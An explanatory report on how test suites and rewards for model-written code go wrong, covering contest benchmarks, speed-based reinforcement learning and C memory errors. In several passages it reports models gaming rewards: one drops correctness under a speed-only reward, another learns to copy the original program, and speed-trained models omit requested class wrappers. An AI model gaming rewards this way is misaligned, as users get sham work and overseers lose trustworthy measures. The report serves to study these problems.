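Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage because it counts each alternative path at a condition or loop. Even so, tests chosen to preserve branch coverage reproduced only 2.4 points of the 12.2-point drop in score. Choosing tests by the wrong programs they reject reproduced 9.7 points, with two or three more tests per task.

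In larger programs, a fault may depend on a combination of inputs rather than on any single line of code. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write test suites for 165 open-source applications from detailed specifications. It then ran each suite on mutants, altered versions of the application that each break one requirement. The best agent's suites, written with Claude Opus 5, rejected 55.5% of the mutants, even though the original applications passed 96.1% of its tests. One specification requires a command to accept several file paths, and one mutant ignores the second path. A test by GPT-5.6 Sol supplied only one path, so the mutant passed.

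### How many accepted programs are wrong

Many published "false-positive rates" measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share depends heavily on how often the model writes correct programs, so it cannot be compared with the false-positive rate used so far.

The best-known early measurement of how often wrong programs pass the tests is in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests. From each dataset, the researchers chose 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved, then read one accepted solution to each and judged whether it was correct.

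| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| APPS | 21 | 60% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, with added tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% |

A script made the added tests by altering existing inputs, for example by raising or lowering a number or swapping characters. It kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. Li and colleagues then removed problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output. Without the second condition, a program that always prints YES could pass.

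The drop from 62% to 4% is too large to be chance, but 4% is only two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The figure also comes from the validation problems, which are used to measure a model. Li and colleagues did not filter the training problems in this way, and those have only about 96 tests each on average, so the 4% error rate may not hold when a model is trained on them with a test-based reward.

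More recent benchmarks still accept wrong programs. LiveCodeBench supplies its own tests for contest problems. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that passed those tests and submitted them to LeetCode's official judge, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a much lower rate for models that repaired faulty programs. Of 216 repairs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests, LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. Part of the difference is probably that a repair can keep most of an existing program, whereas a solution written from scratch may use the wrong algorithm altogether. The same paper cites a rate of 6.5% for a sample of 101 code-completion examples.

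Detection rates depend heavily on which wrong programs are used to measure them. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) evaluated LiveCodeBench's method of generating tests on two collections of wrong programs. The tests caught nearly all the programs in an unfiltered collection, but only slightly more than half in one filtered to keep distinct patterns of error. A high detection rate on an unfiltered collection is therefore weak evidence that the tests will catch a stronger model's subtle mistakes.

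In *OJBench* (2025), a contest benchmark, the pass rate of every model, including strong reasoning models such as o4-mini, fell as the number of tests increased. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses 1,046 submissions that passed the Universal Online Judge's standard tests but later failed on an input found by another user. Shi and colleagues found about 6,000 submissions in a contest dataset whose test results did not match their recorded verdicts.

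### Correct programs that the tests reject

CodeContests also has many false negatives. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the CodeContests tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Of the 122 test-set problems with Python solutions, 35 (29%) had at least one listed solution that failed. The tests for those problems may still accept some correct programs, but passing them can depend on luck as well as correctness.

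One cause is that some problems have several valid outputs. If a program must list tasks so that each comes after the tasks it depends on, two unrelated tasks can go in either order, but a test that stores one expected output rejects the other order. Contest sites handle this with a checker, a small program that decides whether an output satisfies the problem. CodeContests instead compares the output with a stored answer.

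The other cause is that scripts alter inputs automatically. If a problem statement limits an input to positive numbers and a script lowers it from 1 to 0, correct programs may print different answers or crash, because the task doesn't specify how to handle 0. Requiring 30 solutions to agree removes some of these inputs, but another correct solution may still behave differently on those that remain.

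Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who made *CodeContests+*, a version of the dataset with new tests, found that this problem was widespread in the original. Only 67.1% of the original's 1.18 million generated tests satisfied the limits in the problem statements. They also ran 1.72 million submissions with known verdicts on 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of those problems, the original tests accepted at most 10% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The Youden's index of these suites, which counts both the correct programs they accept and the wrong ones they reject, is at most 0.1, although they look excellent when judged only by the wrong programs they reject.

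The alterations that helped AlphaCode's tests catch more wrong programs also produced many invalid tests. Other datasets have similar faults. The audit in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that the extra tests for MBPP reject some correct code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for repairing software projects, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes.

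Expected outputs are another weak point when a language model writes the whole test. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that suites written by models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, although nearly everything they accepted was correct. Of the 164 suites it examined more closely, all from a model with 14 billion parameters, 115 ran properly but failed a correct program because the model had worked out the expected output wrongly, while only 15 crashed. Discarding suites that rejected known correct solutions reduced false rejections to at most 5%, and the remaining suites still rejected 83% to 100% of wrong programs. However, this filter leaves fewer suites and requires known correct solutions.

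## How slow programs pass, and how running time can be rewarded

As with the stretch-sum task, a test suite rejects a correct but slow program only if its inputs are large enough and its time limit is tight enough.

### Two ways to find a duplicate

Suppose the task is to decide whether a list contains the same number twice. Both of these Python functions are correct:

```python
def duplicate_by_pairs(numbers):
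    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if numbers[i] == numbers[j]:
                return True
    return False

def duplicate_by_set(numbers):
    seen = set()
    for x in numbers:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False
```

The first function compares every pair, so a list of n different numbers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The second stores the numbers it has already checked in a set and needs only one lookup per number. Python stores a set as a hash table, which computes a storage position from each number's value, so it can find a number without searching through the others.

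Time complexity describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. The first function takes on the order of n² steps, written O(n²), so doubling the list's length roughly quadruples the work. The second takes O(n) steps on average, so doubling the length roughly doubles the work. The times below assume 30 million comparisons or 10 million lookups per second, which are plausible speeds for Python.

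| Length of list | Pairs to compare | Time | Set lookups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 17 ms | 1,000 | 0.1 ms |
| 20,000 | 200 million | 7 s | 20,000 | 2 ms |
| 200,000 | 20 billion | 11 min | 200,000 | 20 ms |

If the longest test list has 1,000 numbers, both functions pass under any realistic time limit. With 20,000 numbers, both pass under a ten-second limit, but the slow one fails under a two-second limit.

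Even a long list may not expose the slow function. Suppose a generator draws 200,000 random numbers between 1 and 1,000,000. Each comparison then has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a match, so the slow function stops after about a million comparisons on average, which takes about 0.03 seconds. The list exposes the slow function only if it contains no duplicates or if the function reaches the first one late.

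Even a well-chosen test gives only a pass or a failure. Under a two-second limit, a program that takes 0.02 seconds and one that takes 1.9 seconds get the same reward, so GRPO does not favour the faster one.

Models often write correct code that is slower than it could be. BigO(Bench) is a benchmark that checks a program's time complexity as well as its output. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports that Qwen3-32B solved 70.0% of the BigO(Bench) problems, but only 43.5% when the solution also had to be in the best complexity class. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written Python with about 107 human solutions per task. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 89% of the tasks and had an average speed score of 57, where 100 would mean matching or beating every human solution on every task. Failed programs appear to count as zero in this average, so the score for working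 programs alone would be about 64.

### Why the original tests could not rank programs

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, by Chambon, Zheng and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria, describes the most detailed attempt to train models to write faster programs. They started with the Python solutions in CodeContests, the dataset built for AlphaCode.

Its tests were far too small to measure speed. A typical input and its output totaled 18 to 31 characters. Correct human solutions took 0.088 seconds per test on average, and 95% of runs finished within 0.145 seconds. Delays of tens of milliseconds are common on a busy computer and can easily exceed the difference between a good algorithm and a poor one. Chambon and colleagues simulated pairs of programs in which one was 20% slower on average. On tests this short, with about 100 milliseconds of timing noise, a time limit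 identified the faster program only about 55% of the time, even when they chose the best limit afterwards.

They therefore built DMC-Optim, a version of the dataset with two kinds of added tests. One kind checks correctness more strictly, and the other, which they call optimization tests, uses large inputs to separate fast programs from slow ones. A language model with 32 billion parameters wrote ten input generators per problem, and each generator produced 15 inputs. The expected outputs came from human solutions, at least two of which had to agree on all 15. After this check, 352,740 optimization tests remained.

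The earlier examples of added tests that failed correct programs came from this dataset, where such failures were common. In a sample of 257 problems, the stricter correctness tests cut the average false-positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. On 20 problems, that share fell by more than half. On one problem, the new tests failed three-quarters of 332 correct solutions, although the original tests had already rejected every known wrong program.

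Chambon and colleagues handled these failures differently for the two kinds of test. They removed a correctness test if more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different output. A time-out on an optimization test may only mean that the solution is slow, so they removed those tests for time-outs only when more than 90% of correct solutions failed to finish, because such a test cannot separate fast programs from slow ones. They also capped the number of tests they would remove from a problem, and dropped the problem if it still lost more than a quarter of its correct solutions.

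This left 2,723 problems, but larger inputs did not always produce useful differences in running time. A problem qualified for speed training only if the middle half of its test durations spanned at least 30% of the median. About 48% of problems met this condition with the optimization tests, compared with less than 4% with any of the original groups of tests. The final set of 1,302 problems was split into 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation.

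The optimization tests took 0.334 seconds on average, and the slowest 1% took more than 3.7 seconds. But half the tests finished in about a tenth of a second, so accurate timing was still essential.

### Timing on a busy machine

In ordinary training, the tests often run on the same machines that generate the model's answers. This does little harm when the reward depends only on passing, but it makes measured times unreliable.

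To see how unreliable the timings were, Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the training machines, 425 times across 23 problems. Each time, they ranked the program's speed against the same set of human solutions. The best and worst rankings for a problem differed by 41.2 percentage points on average. In the worst case they differed by 73.7 points, enough for the same program to look faster than most human solutions in one run and slower than most in another.

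They could not correct these times afterwards. They compared 36,660 measurements from the training machines with measurements of the same runs on a separate service, and tried four kinds of formula to convert one to the other. All four predicted worse than guessing the average time. Seven training runs that executed the optimization tests locally crashed repeatedly after running out of memory, and none got beyond 1,620 of the planned 5,000 steps.

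The separate service runs each program in isolation on other computers, with 1 GB of memory and a ten-second limit. A program's ranking varied by only about three percentage points across repeated measurements. The service can become faster or slower over time, which would make it unfair to compare old human times with new ones. Rerunning human solutions and adjusting the stored times raised the rank correlation between old and new measurements from 0.54 to 0.96.

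### The simplest speed reward fails

Once running times can be measured reliably, the obvious approach is to give correct programs a higher reward the faster they run. Chambon and colleagues tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B. Their main measure is the share of single attempts that are correct and rank in the fastest 50%, or the fastest 30%, when compared with human solutions to the same problem.

On the original tests, the speed reward raised the top-50% score from 18.0% to 18.9% at best. On the added optimization tests, the score reached 21.7% with the speed reward and 20.6% with a reward for correctness alone, so most of the improvement came from the added tests. The speed reward also lowered the share of correct programs from 46.9% to 43.1%.

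### Before, during or after execution

Chambon and colleagues then compared three places to apply pressure for shorter running times. Unless stated otherwise, the scores here are for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 training steps.

The system can filter the optimization tests before running them. One version kept only tests that human solutions completed in under two seconds on average, and ran them under a matching time limit. This raised the top-50% score to 29.2%. A cut-off of 0.1 seconds removed almost all the useful large inputs, and the score was 20.2%, no better than with the correctness reward.

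The system can stop slow programs during execution. A limit of 0.5 seconds per test gave a top-50% score of 29.4%, while a limit of two seconds gave 22.1%. But stricter limits can remove too much of the training signal. When the limit for each test was based on how long human solutions took on it, so many groups contained no successful program that training became very slow. Chambon and colleagues stopped those runs after 5,000 steps, with correctness 17 to 27% lower than in comparable runs.

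The system can let a program finish, rank its time on each test against the human times, and check whether the average rank is good enough. Requiring an average rank in the top 30% gave the best scores, 31.3% on the top-50% measure and 19.1% on the top-30% measure.

This comparison could favour the last method, because the evaluation also ranks programs against human solutions. But when Chambon and colleagues evaluated the models under 60 speed criteria, including time limits and filtered tests, the model trained with the top-30% rule scored within one percentage point of the best model on 52 of them.

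They also removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation to avoid magnifying tiny timing differences, and used larger batches so that random differences would tend to cancel out.

### Speed credit only for correct programs

The reward must also combine speed with correctness. The next table compares several ways to do this for the 7-billion-parameter model, with ranking after execution.

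| Reward | Correct | Correct and in top 50% | Correct and in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Reward for being correct, plus a fixed bonus if fast | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Reward for being correct, plus a bonus that grows with speed | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Separate scores for correctness and speed, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
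| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the first three rewards, a wrong program gets the lowest score, however quickly it runs. Adding separate scores for correctness and speed lets a fast but wrong program earn partial credit. When only speed was rewarded, the model lost its ability to write correct programs, since a program can finish very quickly by doing none of the work.

A bonus that grows smoothly with speed did worse than a fixed threshold, although it would seem to offer more information. This is probably because the smooth bonus also passes small timing errors into the update, as Chambon and colleagues suggest. A threshold ignores these errors unless the program's running time is close to it.

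The gate mattered much less for CWM 32B, a stronger model. Adding separate scores gave 68.3% correct and 31.0% in the top 30%, compared with 70.2% and 30.9% when the model had to meet both conditions. A model that usually writes correct programs probably has fewer chances to be rewarded for the speed of wrong ones.

### How much faster the programs became

The next table gives results for three models. The middle row for each model separates the effect of better tests from the effect of rewarding speed.

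| Model and training | Correct | Correct and in top 50% | Correct and in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, added tests, correctness reward | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, top-30% speed rule | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, added tests, correctness reward | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
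| Qwen 2.5 32B, top-30% speed rule | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| CWM 32B, original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
| CWM 32B, added tests, correctness reward | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| CWM 32B, top-30% speed rule | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |

The speed gains are large for every model and far exceed the variation between repeated runs, about 1.4 percentage points either way on the top-50% score. Whether correctness stays stable, as Chambon and colleagues conclude, depends on the comparison. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the share of correct programs under the speed rule was slightly higher than after training on the original tests, but 4.3 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward on the added tests. A variant that first rewarded correctness and then gave a speed bonus in steps avoided most of this loss, with 59.6% of programs correct and 21.8% in the top 30%.

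The gains partly carried over to LiveCodeBench. For each problem, Chambon and colleagues compared the working program of median speed from each model's 20 attempts. CWM's program was faster after speed training in 82.9% of comparisons, excluding ties. But the share of correct attempts fell from 56.4% to 53.9%, with most of the loss on hard problems.

### Faster input or a better algorithm

A program can run faster without having a better time complexity. In the duplicate task, a model could write a program that reads the list more efficiently but still compares every pair.

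Chambon and colleagues took 20 attempts per problem from CWM with speed training and 20 from CWM without it, and compared the fastest working solution from each. Another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, classified the differences. In 47% of the comparisons it could classify, the speed-trained model's solution was faster because of faster input and output, and in another 34% because of small savings such as avoiding unnecessary copies or stopping a loop early.

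The speed-trained model beat the standard model with a better complexity class in 13% of these comparisons, and the fastest human solutions did so in 22% of theirs. Compared directly with the speed-trained model, the human solutions were faster on 153 of 227 problems.

These percentages are approximate. GPT-OSS identified the faster program only 68% of the time, and Chambon and colleagues discarded comparisons that it rarely got right. They then checked its labels by hand and agreed with its complexity judgments in 94.8% of cases. The discarded comparisons may include more unusual algorithms, which would be harder to recognize than faster input.

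Training for speed also led models to leave out class wrappers and other parts of the requested interface, because these slowed the program slightly and the training tests did not require them.

### Rewards based on improvement

Afterburner starts from an existing program and improves it over several rounds. In each round, the model receives the task, the current program and its measured running time or memory use, then writes a new version. Du and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to do this. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for using the required answer format, for correctness, and for the relative saving in time or memory.

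The formula does not restrict the speed reward to correct programs. Suppose the starting program is wrong and takes one second, and the parts of the reward have equal weight. A rewrite that is still wrong but finishes almost instantly gets −0.5 for correctness and about +0.76 for speed, for a total of 0.26. A correct rewrite that takes three seconds gets +1 for correctness and −0.96 for speed, for a total of 0.04. The wrong program would receive the higher reward. (Both also receive the same format reward.)

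On 300 test tasks, the results moved in both directions:

| Result | Before training | After training, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than every human solution | 0.67% | 8.00% |
| Within the human range | 27.00% | 46.33% |
| Slower than every human solution | 0.33% | 7.33% |
| Failed the tests | 72.00% | 38.33% |

Among the programs that passed, the share slower than every human solution rose from about 1% to 12%, so the increase in very slow programs is not just a result of more programs passing. Du and colleagues attribute this to the model exploring more unusual approaches. The lack of a correctness gate may also contribute, but they did not isolate its effect.

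*RLPF*, whose small rewards for failed programs appeared earlier, does use a gate. It also measures speed relative to two known solutions, so that a one-second saving can mean different things on different tasks. If the ordinary solution takes T_b seconds, an expert's solution takes T_r and the model's takes T_c, the main speed score is

(T_b − T_c) / (T_b − T_r),

limited to values between 0 and 1. With an ordinary time of ten seconds and an expert time of two, a four-second program closes three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. It gets another 0.16 for beating the ordinary solution, and would get 0.10 more for matching the expert. Every correct program receives at least 0.15, which is more than any failed program can earn.

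Training Qwen3-32B this way raised the share of working programs on PerfCodeBench, a benchmark of performance-sensitive tasks, from 11.1% to 54.6%. The average speed score rose from 8.1% to 38.6%, but this average counts failed programs as zero. Dividing it by the share of working programs gives the average for working programs alone, which was about 73% before training and 71% after. The overall gain therefore came from solving more tasks, and the average working program got no closer to the expert's speed. Training could still have improved speed somewhat, since the newly solved tasks may have been harder to optimize.

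### Simulated processor time

Another way to avoid noisy timing is to simulate the computer. An earlier project, PIE, found that ordinary timing could make identical programs appear to differ in speed by a factor of 1.91. The simulator gem5 runs a program on a modelled processor and counts its clock ticks, so the same program always gets the same count, however busy the real machine is.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used gem5 to train Qwen3-1.7B to speed up C++ contest programs. A rewrite got zero reward if it failed any test. Otherwise, its reward was the original program's simulated running time divided by the rewrite's, so a program twice as fast got 2 and an exact copy got 1.

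Before training, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. Copying the original was a safe way to get a reward of 1, and the model learned to do this under both GRPO and a similar algorithm called RLOO. After training, more than 98% of its programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original on average.

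Their alternative, TailRL, gives more weight to rare high rewards. For each possible reward level, it divides the credit equally among the attempts that exceed that level. Suppose a group of 16 contains one program that is four times as fast as the original, eight copies of the original and seven wrong programs. The nine correct programs share the credit for rewards from 0 to 1, and the fast program gets all the credit from 1 to 4.

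| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus group mean | TailRL credit minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as fast | 4 | +3.25 | +2.86 |
| Copy of the original | 1 | +0.25 | −0.14 |
| Wrong program | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

In this group, subtracting the ordinary mean encourages the copies, while TailRL discourages them. After training with TailRL, the average reward reached 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. The model also wrote more wrong programs than it did when trained with GRPO. TailRL is therefore most useful when a system can generate many programs and select the fastest one that passes reliable tests.

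The comparison also separates the effect of timing noise from that of the reward design. The model trained with GRPO still settled on copying, even though the simulated times were exact and wrong programs earned no credit for speed. However, a speedup on the simulated processor may be smaller on a real one.

### Making whole software projects faster

In a large project, the slow part may be hard to find. Suppose a function accounts for 5% of a program's running time. Making it ten times faster reduces the total by only 4.5%, even though a test of that function alone would show a tenfold speedup.

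*SWE-fficiency* (2025) asks models to speed up real software projects on realistic workloads while preserving their behaviour. Chambon and colleagues cite its finding that Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced correct changes 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speedup. The models tended to make superficial improvements and had trouble finding the code that experts had changed. *FormulaCode* (2026) found that coding agents outperformed experts on some kinds of optimization but struggled when the human solution moved work into lower-level system code.

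*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since improved these results by giving an agent feedback from a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time. With GPT-5.1, 74% of the agent's changes matched an expert's speedup on a smaller version of SWE-fficiency, compared with 26% for the general coding agent OpenHands. On GSO, another benchmark drawn from real projects, the figures were 39.2% and 19.6%. Both agents used the same model, so much of the earlier difficulty came from how the agent searched for and tested improvements.

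Newer benchmarks also measure speed in ways that make it harder for a superficial change to score well. *SWE-Opt* (2026) hides its performance tests from the agent and reports separately how often a model achieves a statistically reliable speedup and how large the speedup is. *Accelerate Bench* (November 2026) measures the running time of whole applications. Agents must find opportunities for speedup themselves, and may change compiler options and runtime settings as well as the code.

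These benchmarks evaluate finished agents, and using them as training rewards would take much more computation. Chambon and colleagues trained only on single-file Python programs, and each training run of a 32-billion-parameter model still occupied 32 computers, each with several H100 processors, for about a day and a half. In a full project, every attempt may require a long build and several timings before the system can calculate a reward.

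## Memory errors that compile and run without a visible fault

A program in C or C++ can print the right answer on every test, within the time limit, and still read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers can often exploit such errors. According to *MallocSan* (2026), which describes a tool for finding them, the major makers of operating systems and browsers attribute 65–70% of their reported vulnerabilities in recent years to memory errors.

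### How C and C++ lay out memory

A running C program keeps most of its data in two areas. The stack holds the local variables of each function call, and later calls reuse that space. The heap holds blocks that the program requests with `malloc` (or `new` in C++) and returns with `free` (or `delete`). A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address.

The elements of an array lie next to each other in memory. To find element i, the program multiplies i by the size of one element and adds the result to the array's starting address. It does not check whether element i exists.

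| Mistake | Example | Why a test may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | Writing a fifth element to an array of four | The bytes after the array may be unused |
| Use after free | Reading a record after freeing its block | Much of the old content may remain until the program reuses the block |
| Uninitialised read | Adding numbers to a total that has no starting value | The memory may happen to contain 0 |
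| Signed overflow | Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 in a 32-bit integer | The tests may use only small numbers |

Signed overflow is an arithmetic error, but it can cause a memory error. If a program computes the size of a block and the result overflows, the block may be too small for the data.

*Revelio* (2026), which uses language models to search for memory errors, distinguishes spatial errors, such as out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), from temporal ones, such as use after free (CWE-416). The numbers come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

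### Undefined behaviour

All four mistakes are normally undefined behaviour. Since the language defines no result, the program may crash, print a wrong answer or print the right one, and the compiler has followed the standard in every case.

Compilers also assume that undefined behaviour never occurs, to make programs faster. Suppose a programmer writes `if (x + 1 < x)` to detect overflow in a signed integer. The condition can be true only if the addition overflows, which is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may delete the check. Clang, a C compiler, removes this check only when optimisation is on. A test of the unoptimised program could therefore pass while the optimised program fails on the same input.

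The result can also depend on the operating system, the library that manages the heap, or the length of the input. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026) warns that developers may wrongly dismiss these differences as GCC compiler bugs.

### One write past an array of four

Suppose a program must read up to four non-zero scores, followed by a 0 that marks the end, and print the scores in reverse order. The program also has a flag that controls access to an administrator menu. A real program would set the flag after checking a password, but in this example it should always stay 0.

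```c
#include <stdio.h>
#include <stdlib.h>

int main(void) {
    int *scores = malloc(4 * sizeof(int));
    int *admin = malloc(sizeof(int));
    int x, n = 0;
    *admin = 0;

    do {
        if (scanf("%d", &x) != 1) return 1;
        scores[n] = x;
        n++;
    } while (x != 0);

    for (int i = n - 2; i >= 0; i--)
        printf("%d\n", scores[i]);
    if (*admin)
        printf("admin menu\n");
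    return 0;
}
```

The loop stores the closing 0 as well as the scores. Three scores and the 0 fit in the array. With four scores, the loop writes the 0 to `scores[4]`, one element past the end.

The program compiles because its syntax and types are correct, and C allows any integer as an index. The value of `n` depends on the input, so the compiler cannot determine how far the loop will go.

The tests can pass because the heap often provides more space than the program requested. On 64-bit Linux with the standard GNU C library, a request for 16 bytes returns a block with 24 usable bytes. For the input 7, 3, 9, 5, 0, the extra write lands in the unused part of the block, and the program correctly prints 5, 9, 3, 7.

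AddressSanitizer, a tool built into GCC and Clang, detects the error on the same input. When compiled with `-fsanitize=address`, the program stops at the fifth write and reports a "heap-buffer-overflow", a write of 4 bytes located 0 bytes after a 16-byte region. If the build includes debugging information, the report also gives the line of the faulty write and the line that allocated the block.

A longer input makes the fault exploitable. Without the sanitizer, the two blocks normally lie next to each other in this small program:

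| Element written | Bytes from the start of `scores` | What is stored there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0–15 | The four scores |
| 4 and 5 | 16–23 | Nothing |
| 6 and 7 | 24–31 | The size of the next block, for the library's own use |
| 8 | 32–35 | The `admin` flag |

If a user enters nine non-zero scores, the ninth therefore overwrites the flag, and the unoptimised program prints "admin menu". In other programs, an overflow can replace the address of the code that runs next, which may let an attacker take control.

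With optimisation on, the menu may not appear. No valid write to `scores` can change `admin`, so the compiler may assume the flag is still 0 and remove the check. The loop still writes past the array, but this attack no longer works.

Ordinary tests would probably not include nine scores, because the task allows only four, but an attacker could enter nine anyway. The loop should stop before storing the 0 and should reject a fifth score. The equivalent program in safe Rust would stop with an error at the first write past the end of the array.

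### What the tools detect and what they cost

Sanitizers are checks that the compiler adds to a program and that run with it. The overheads below are typical but vary widely between programs.

| Tool | What it can detect | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings | Some uninitialised variables and fixed indexes outside an array | Slightly longer compilation |
| AddressSanitizer (ASan) | Out-of-bounds access, use after free, freeing a block twice | About 2 times the running time, and more memory |
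| MemorySanitizer (MSan) | Decisions that depend on uninitialised memory | About 3 times the running time |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) | Signed overflow, invalid shifts, some bad indexes and pointers | Usually less than ASan |
| ThreadSanitizer (TSan) | Data races between threads | About 5 to 15 times the running time, and much more memory |
| Fuzzing | Inputs that crash the program or trigger a sanitizer | Minutes to days of repeated runs |
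| Symbolic execution | Inputs that lead to an error along a particular path | Rises steeply with the number of paths |

ASan tracks which bytes the program may use and checks each access before it happens. It places forbidden zones around every block, so a write just past the end lands in one of them. It also delays the reuse of freed blocks so that it can still detect later accesses to them. However, ASan can miss an access far enough past the end to land in another valid block, and it normally misses an overflow from one field of a struct into the next.

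The program's libraries generally need to be instrumented with MSan too, or MSan may report errors where there are none. ASan, MSan and TSan need separate builds, so a verifier that uses all three must compile and run each program three times. UBSan can share a build with ASan.

Some undefined behaviour has no practical effect. For instance, a hash function may rely on signed sums wrapping round and give the intended result with the chosen compiler. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* treats such "harmless" cases as false positives, but adds that even simple trials of UBSan have caught many real bugs.

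A sanitizer checks only the paths that the program executes. If no test of the scores program contains more than three scores, ASan reports nothing, even though every test runs the loop that contains the fault.

Fuzzing searches for inputs that reach such faults. A fuzzer usually keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them further. A crash or a sanitizer report is enough to reveal a fault, so the fuzzer does not need expected outputs. If it supplies random digits from 0 to 9, the first four are all non-zero about 66% of the time, so it would expose the faulty loop almost immediately. A fault that occurs for only one value of a 32-bit number is much harder to find by chance.

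Symbolic execution derives inputs from the program itself. KLEE, a tool for C, treats the input as unknown values and follows both outcomes of each condition that depends on them. On the scores program, it would follow the path on which the first four numbers are not 0, detect the write past the end of the array, and use a constraint solver to find numbers that lead there, such as 1, 1, 1, 1. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion paths, so KLEE usually explores only some of them.

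### How often model-written code has these errors

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared C++ programs by three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) with human solutions to the same CodeContests problems. They compiled the programs with ASan and UBSan and ran them on the problems' public tests.

Among programs that ran on at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 15.5% of those written by models and 4.3% of those written by people. Signed overflow was about eight times as common in the model-written code, and heap overflow about ten times as common. The models' programs were also more often wrong, which could explain some of the gap. The odds of a violation were still about twice as high for the models' programs after adjustment for code length and the share of tests passed.

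The rate for human-written solutions also matters for training. The contest sites had accepted all of them, but about one in 23 triggered a sanitizer on the public tests alone.

Mahmud and colleagues also used ESBMC, a bounded model checker that considers all possible inputs but follows loops for only a limited number of steps. Of the programs that the sanitizers could test, ESBMC flagged 1,280 and the sanitizers flagged 657, with only 120 flagged by both. ESBMC can find errors on inputs that no test contains. It may also flag overflow on numbers larger than the problem allows, which could help explain why it flagged human code slightly more often than model-written code.

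Memory errors in large projects are harder to avoid. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *SecureVibeBench*, a set of 105 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 41 open-source C and C++ projects. They traced each vulnerability to the change that introduced it, then asked coding agents to make the same change from a description that did not mention security. They ran the projects' own tests, an average of 434 per task, to check whether the agent's version behaved like the human one. They also used a known attack input to check for the original vulnerability and the static analyser Semgrep to look for new ones.

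The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct code on 46.7% of tasks but code that was both correct and secure on only 23.8%. Almost half of its correct solutions failed a security check. Chen and colleagues checked by hand 120 pieces of code that Semgrep had flagged, and found that about half were false alarms. But across all the agents, only 4.9% of attempts failed because of Semgrep's findings alone, so false alarms explain little of the overall gap.

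*LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) used only static analysis. It tested ten models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 84 C and C++ prompts based on known types of weakness. CodeQL, an analyser that searches code for known patterns of error, found 37 types of weakness in the generated code, and another analyser, Snyk Code, found 10. When the models were instructed to write secure code, CodeQL found 29 types and Snyk Code found 12. Each type counts once however many programs contain it, so these totals are a poor measure of how often the code is unsafe. CodeQL also skipped programs that did not compile.

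In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) ran CodeQL on programs written for 5,000 C tasks. Of CodeLlama 7B's programs, 45.6% did not compile and CodeQL flagged another 48.5%, leaving about 6% that compiled without a finding. The model then revised its programs up to three times, using the compiler's messages, CodeQL's findings and advice drawn from earlier repairs. Among programs that compiled, this raised the share without a finding from 10.9% to 73.4%.

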